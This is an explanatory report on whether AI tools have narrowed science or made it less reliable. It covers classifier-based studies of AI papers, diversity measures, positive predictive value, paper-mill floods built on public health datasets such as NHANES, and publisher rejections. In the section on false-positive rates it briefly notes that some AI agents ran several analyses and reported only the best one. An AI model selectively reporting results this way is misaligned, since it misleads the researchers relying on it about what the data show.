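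To find the AI papers, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to classify titles and abstracts. They trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences and a random sample of other papers. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, and the classifier's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. It made some mistakes, such as flagging a geology paper for words like "deep" and "representing". It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the papers it classified.

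Most of this evidence predates LLMs. About 4.8 million of the papers (12%) date from 2023 or later, and the most common methods in the flagged papers include older techniques such as support vector machines and convolutional neural networks. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the papers from 2023 onwards and got similar results, which they call preliminary. The classifier also misses most of what an AI research assistant does. If a biologist has a chatbot write her analysis code and doesn't mention it in the abstract, the classifier counts her paper as not using AI.

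Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, but these ratios are weak evidence of AI's effect. They also compared scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records and never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters published only 9.6% more papers a year and received 24.5% more citations.

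Part of the larger gap may come from how the researchers identified adopters. In their analysis of careers, they counted anyone with at least one AI paper as an adopter, and prolific scientists have more chances to write one. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, an author of two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as an adopter, and an author of 40 would have a 26% chance.

### What "knowledge extent" measures

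Like Bao and colleagues, Hao and colleagues measured variety with embeddings, using 768 numbers per paper. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. For each group, they averaged the embeddings to find the centre, then measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. This distance is the group's knowledge extent. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the other papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

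Suppose five papers lie along a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their centre is 3 and their extent, the distance from the centre to the farthest paper, is 2. If the papers lay at 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, the extent would still be 2, even though most of them would be about the same thing. If they lay at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the one unusual paper would move the centre to 4 and raise the extent to 6. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy of each group, which is lower when papers crowd into a few areas. The AI papers had lower entropy too.

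The result shows that AI papers are slightly less varied as a group than an equal number of other papers. Hao and colleagues also say that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. That would follow only if AI papers replaced more varied work, and the comparison can't show whether they did. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, would probably also be less varied than papers that don't.

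Their evidence on data is more worrying. AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 in the early machine-learning period to 0.43 since 2023. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's earlier citations or funding. If scientists increasingly choose questions that already have large datasets, they may neglect questions that require collecting new data.

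Hao and colleagues also measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. It was 22% lower among papers citing AI work. For example, ten papers that cite the same original form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement 22% lower than that would mean about seven such pairs.

They interpret this as crowds of researchers working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. The pattern could also arise because many AI papers introduce tools. A biologist and a geologist who use the same image classifier will both cite it, but have no reason to cite each other. The papers citing an AI paper spread over a slightly wider area than the papers citing other work, which fits this explanation.

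### Whole fields since 2015

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues looked at how whole fields changed from year to year, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers in computer science, mathematics and physics came from arXiv, and those in the health and life sciences from PubMed Central. For each measure, they fitted a line whose slope could change after 2022, then tested whether it did.

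To measure topic diversity, the researchers counted how often each paper used each scientific term and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers from the same field and year. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If one paper's terms are half "butterfly" and half "migration", and another's are half "butterfly" and half "parasite", the distance is 0.71. Two random papers share very few terms, so the average distance is close to 0.98 and even important changes in diversity barely move it.

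The similarity between papers barely changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, but this began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. The field was increasingly focused on AI. "Large language models" was not among its 1,000 most common terms in 2015 but ranked 21st in 2025.

Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike much faster after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of this to standard passages about licences, competing interests and author contributions, which journals increasingly require. After they removed 105 terms associated with these passages, the change in pace was no longer statistically significant in either field.

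The removed terms include "datasets", "publicly available", "statistical analysis" and "study design", which authors also use to describe their research. If more biomedical papers were analysing the same public datasets, removing those terms would hide some of the convergence.

In the filtered data, the rise in similarity among health sciences papers still sped up slightly. One test favoured a real acceleration by about seven to one, but the evidence disappeared when the researchers left out 2025, so they don't treat it as a lasting change. The change may only have begun to show in 2025, and data for 2026 should help to settle this. In a separate analysis of abstracts, Bao and colleagues also found that the range of topics in medicine narrowed after ChatGPT's release.

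The paper's title is fair for topics but a little too strong for everything else. The average number of references in a health sciences paper grew by 0.9 a year before 2023 and by 2.6 a year afterwards. In the life sciences, the growth rose from 1.2 to 3.1 a year. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers may have started using LLMs for literature reviews. They also had only three years of data after 2022 and used a strict significance threshold, so they could easily have missed a moderate change.

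Low use of LLMs can't explain the lack of change. One team estimated from word frequencies that authors used LLMs in 52% of PubMed Central papers in 2024 and 77% in 2025, according to the Chinese news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026). These figures include papers in which an LLM only corrected the grammar.

### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Hao and colleagues | Bekkerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
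| Years | 1980–2025 | 2015–2025 |
| Fields | Six natural sciences, including medicine | Computer science, mathematics, physics, health and life sciences |
| Comparison | Papers using AI methods and other papers | All papers in a field, year by year |
| Measure of breadth | Distance from the centre to the furthest paper | Average distance between two random papers |
| Result | AI papers cover 4.63% less | Little change after 2022, with some doubt about health |

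The results are compatible. A random sample of 1,000 papers from Hao and colleagues' data would contain only seven or eight AI papers, so a slightly narrower range among those would hardly affect the whole sample. The measures also capture different changes. A field could lose its most unusual papers with almost no change in the average distance between papers, and it could become more crowded while keeping a few unusual ones.

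Neither study tests whether AI research assistants change what people study. Hao and colleagues' classifier misses most use of assistants, and Bekkerman and colleagues didn't separate papers by whether the authors used an LLM. The data also end in 2025, the year coding agents became publicly available, so most of the papers come from projects that began without them. The claim that LLMs have narrowed science is unproven for now, and is most likely to turn out to be true in the health sciences.

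### How many positive findings are true?

A field can study a narrow range of questions and still answer them correctly. How often its published findings are right depends partly on what share of the hypotheses it tests are true. In the earlier example where 2% of the tested hypotheses were true, about three in four positive results were wrong.

The share of positive findings that are true is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, P is the power of the test (its chance of detecting a true effect) and α is its false-positive rate, then

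PPV = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

The numerator is the share of all tests that give a correct positive, and the denominator is that share plus the share that give a false positive. In the first row of the table, correct positives make up 0.08 of all tests and false positives 0.045, so the PPV is 0.08/0.125, or 64%.

| True hypotheses (π) | Power (P) | False-positive rate (α) | Positive findings that are true |
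|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 69% |

Halving the share of true hypotheses, or letting the false-positive rate rise to 20%, leaves most positive findings false. The odds that a positive finding is true are π/(1 − π) × P/α, where π is the share of true hypotheses, P is the power and α is the false-positive rate. Raising the power from 0.8 to 1, the maximum, therefore improves the odds by only a quarter, while cutting α from 0.05 to 0.01 improves them fivefold.

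AI research assistants could raise or lower each of these numbers. They lower π if people use them to test thousands of pairings that nobody had reason to expect, but raise π if they steer scientists away from ideas that earlier studies have ruled out. So far, though, LLMs have been poor at choosing between untested ideas.

The false-positive rate rises when an agent tries several analyses and reports the best one, as some agents did when their instructions encouraged it. With four independent attempts at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%, and with five it is 23%. Trying more analyses also raises the chance of detecting a true effect, but even if that chance reached 100%, a 20% false-positive rate would leave only 36% of positive findings true when one hypothesis in ten is true. An agent can lower the false-positive rate by running every defensible analysis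 and reporting all the results, or by finding a bug before publication.

An assistant can increase a study's statistical power by working out how large a sample it needs or finding a larger dataset, but an LLM that labels the data badly can reduce power by hiding real differences between groups.

The formula uses a single known number for α, which is optimistic for studies that only observe people. For example, people who take vitamins may also earn more and smoke less. In a large enough survey, vitamins will then be significantly linked to good health even if they do nothing, so the real false-positive rate can be far above 5%. Nobody knows the values of π, P and α for AI-assisted research, so we can't use the formula to tell whether such research is more or less reliable than other research.

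### Thousands of papers from the same databases

Public health databases are a good place to look for a falling π and a rising α. Anyone can download data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey of people's health and diet, and test whether some factor is associated with some illness. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES data to link a single factor to a health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and 9 October 2024.

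*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets and found signs that paper mills were exploiting nine of them. These include NHANES, UK Biobank and FAERS, the US database of reported drug side effects. The number of papers using the nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about twice the 11,400 or so forecast from the trend before 2023.

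The titles also became more alike. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), written for people who review medical evidence, reports that among papers using CDC WONDER, one of the nine datasets, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. It also describes a common title template consisting of a predictor, an outcome, a population and a dataset.

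That template makes false findings easy to produce. Suppose a database has 50 possible predictors and 40 possible outcomes, and 1% of the 2,000 pairings are real. Testing them all at 80% power and the 5% threshold gives 16 true findings and 99 false ones, so only 14% of the findings are true. A researcher who reported all 2,000 tests would use a much stricter threshold to correct for their number. But if 115 teams each publish one significant pairing, no single paper shows the total number of tests, so reviewers cannot demand the correction.

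Spick and colleagues' excess of 11,577 papers measures growth in output, not quality, and some of that growth may be good research by people who could now write it up faster. They picked the nine datasets partly because output had departed from its earlier trend, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 27.

### What Frontiers turned away

Publishers are trying to stop these papers. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that *Frontiers in Pharmacology* published about 30 studies using FAERS in 2023 and more than 120 in 2024. Its publisher, Frontiers, then began to require new experiments or data from the authors' own institution. The rule first applied to papers using Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic differences to test whether one trait causes another. In 2025 Frontiers extended it to all papers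 based on simple queries of public data.

According to Frontiers' own *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), Mendelian randomisation submissions fell by 61% in the first month after the rule and by more than 70% by September 2025. The publisher had rejected 5,513 of these submissions since July 2024 and 1,382 NHANES manuscripts since May 2025.

Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, gave a larger figure in a September 2026 MedPage Today report. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in one year because they were simple queries of public data. More than 3,000 of them used NHANES.

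Frontiers rejected the 12,000 manuscripts for lacking new data, whether or not AI wrote them, so the figure isn't a count of AI-written papers. The total also depends on how strictly editors apply the rule, and a publisher has an interest in looking strict. Authors can send rejected manuscripts to journals without such a rule, so part of the problem may have moved to other publishers as submissions to Frontiers fell.

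Small gaps in screening can matter a great deal at a large publisher. Springer Nature says on its *Research Integrity* page that it received more than 3.1 million submissions in 2025 and published 539,000 articles. If it had also published 1% of the remaining submissions, it would have added about 25,600 papers, increasing its total by almost 5%.

### AI, paper mills or pressure to publish?

Spick and colleagues attribute the growth partly to AI-assisted and formulaic workflows. The timing supports this, since the number of papers rose far above the earlier trend after chatbots arrived. But their counts don't show which papers used an LLM, and a person with a template and a free dataset can write such a paper without one.

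Paper mills are a separate cause, though they can use the same tools. A mill needs many plausible manuscripts that differ enough to sell to different authors, and a database with thousands of possible pairings provides the material for them. Arch Mainous, an editor at Frontiers, warned in February 2025 that mills could exploit NHANES this way. Lacsina reports in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that a screening tool has flagged 250,000 cancer studies with signs of mill production. A flag isn't proof of fraud, and it doesn't show LLM use, because paper mills can operate without LLMs.

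Spick and colleagues found that the number of papers from the nine datasets rose 4.2-fold in China between 2022 and 2025 and 1.9-fold in the rest of the world. Paper mills or local promotion rules could explain the gap, as could the legitimate use of LLMs to help people write in a second language.

Many of these authors probably didn't buy anything or break any rules. Simone Ragavooloo, who works on research integrity at Frontiers, says the trend "likely also includes well-meaning authors" in a system that rewards output. Frontiers also cautions against blaming AI itself. In *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026), the neuroscientist Tim Requarth argues that AI speeds up a reward system that was already pushing scientists towards safe, quick papers. He cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of members of a US scientific society said that projects with quick results had too much influence on the direction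 of research.

Pressure to publish explains why people want these papers, but it was already strong in 2015 and can't by itself explain a sudden rise after 2022. Easier writing and analysis fit the timing better. Most likely, LLMs made it much easier to produce papers that already advanced careers and made money for paper mills. The available counts can't show how much of the growth would have happened without LLMs.

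### Has reliability changed since 2022?

Researchers cannot yet tie any direct measure of reliability to scientists' use of AI. The large replication projects described earlier tested papers from 2018 or before, so they provide a baseline but no later figure to compare with it.

A new replication project would have to be large to detect even a serious decline. If 64% of findings are true and each repeat study has 80% power, about 52% of findings should replicate, including false findings, which each have a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction by luck. If the share of tested hypotheses that are true halved from 10% to 5%, the replication rate would fall to about 38%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 190 papers from each period, more than the 164 in the 2026 project. The researchers would also have to know which of the newer papers involved AI, and many authors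 don't disclose this.

Counting statistical errors would take less work. Software can recalculate a p-value from the other numbers in a paper and flag a mismatch. If a paper gives a *t* statistic of 2.10 with 28 degrees of freedom, the p-value should be about 0.045, so the software would flag a printed 0.01. But the count would reveal little about formulaic papers, whose arithmetic may be perfect. LLMs could also make mismatches rarer by copying results correctly from statistical output, without making the findings more likely to be true.

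Retractions lag too far behind publication to show much about AI's effect on reliability. In July 2025 Frontiers announced that it would retract 122 articles, most of them from 2022, because a network of authors and editors had reviewed papers with undisclosed conflicts of interest (Retraction Watch, *Frontiers to retract 122 articles, links thousands in other publishers’ journals*, 2025). This had nothing to do with AI. The publisher said that more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers also deserved scrutiny (*Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network*, 2025). A jump in retractions in 2025 or 2026 may therefore reflect misconduct from before ChatGPT, or closer checking by a publisher.

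Invented references have clearly become more common with LLM use, but they don't show whether published results are becoming less reliable, because a paper can cite a source that doesn't exist and still report a true result.
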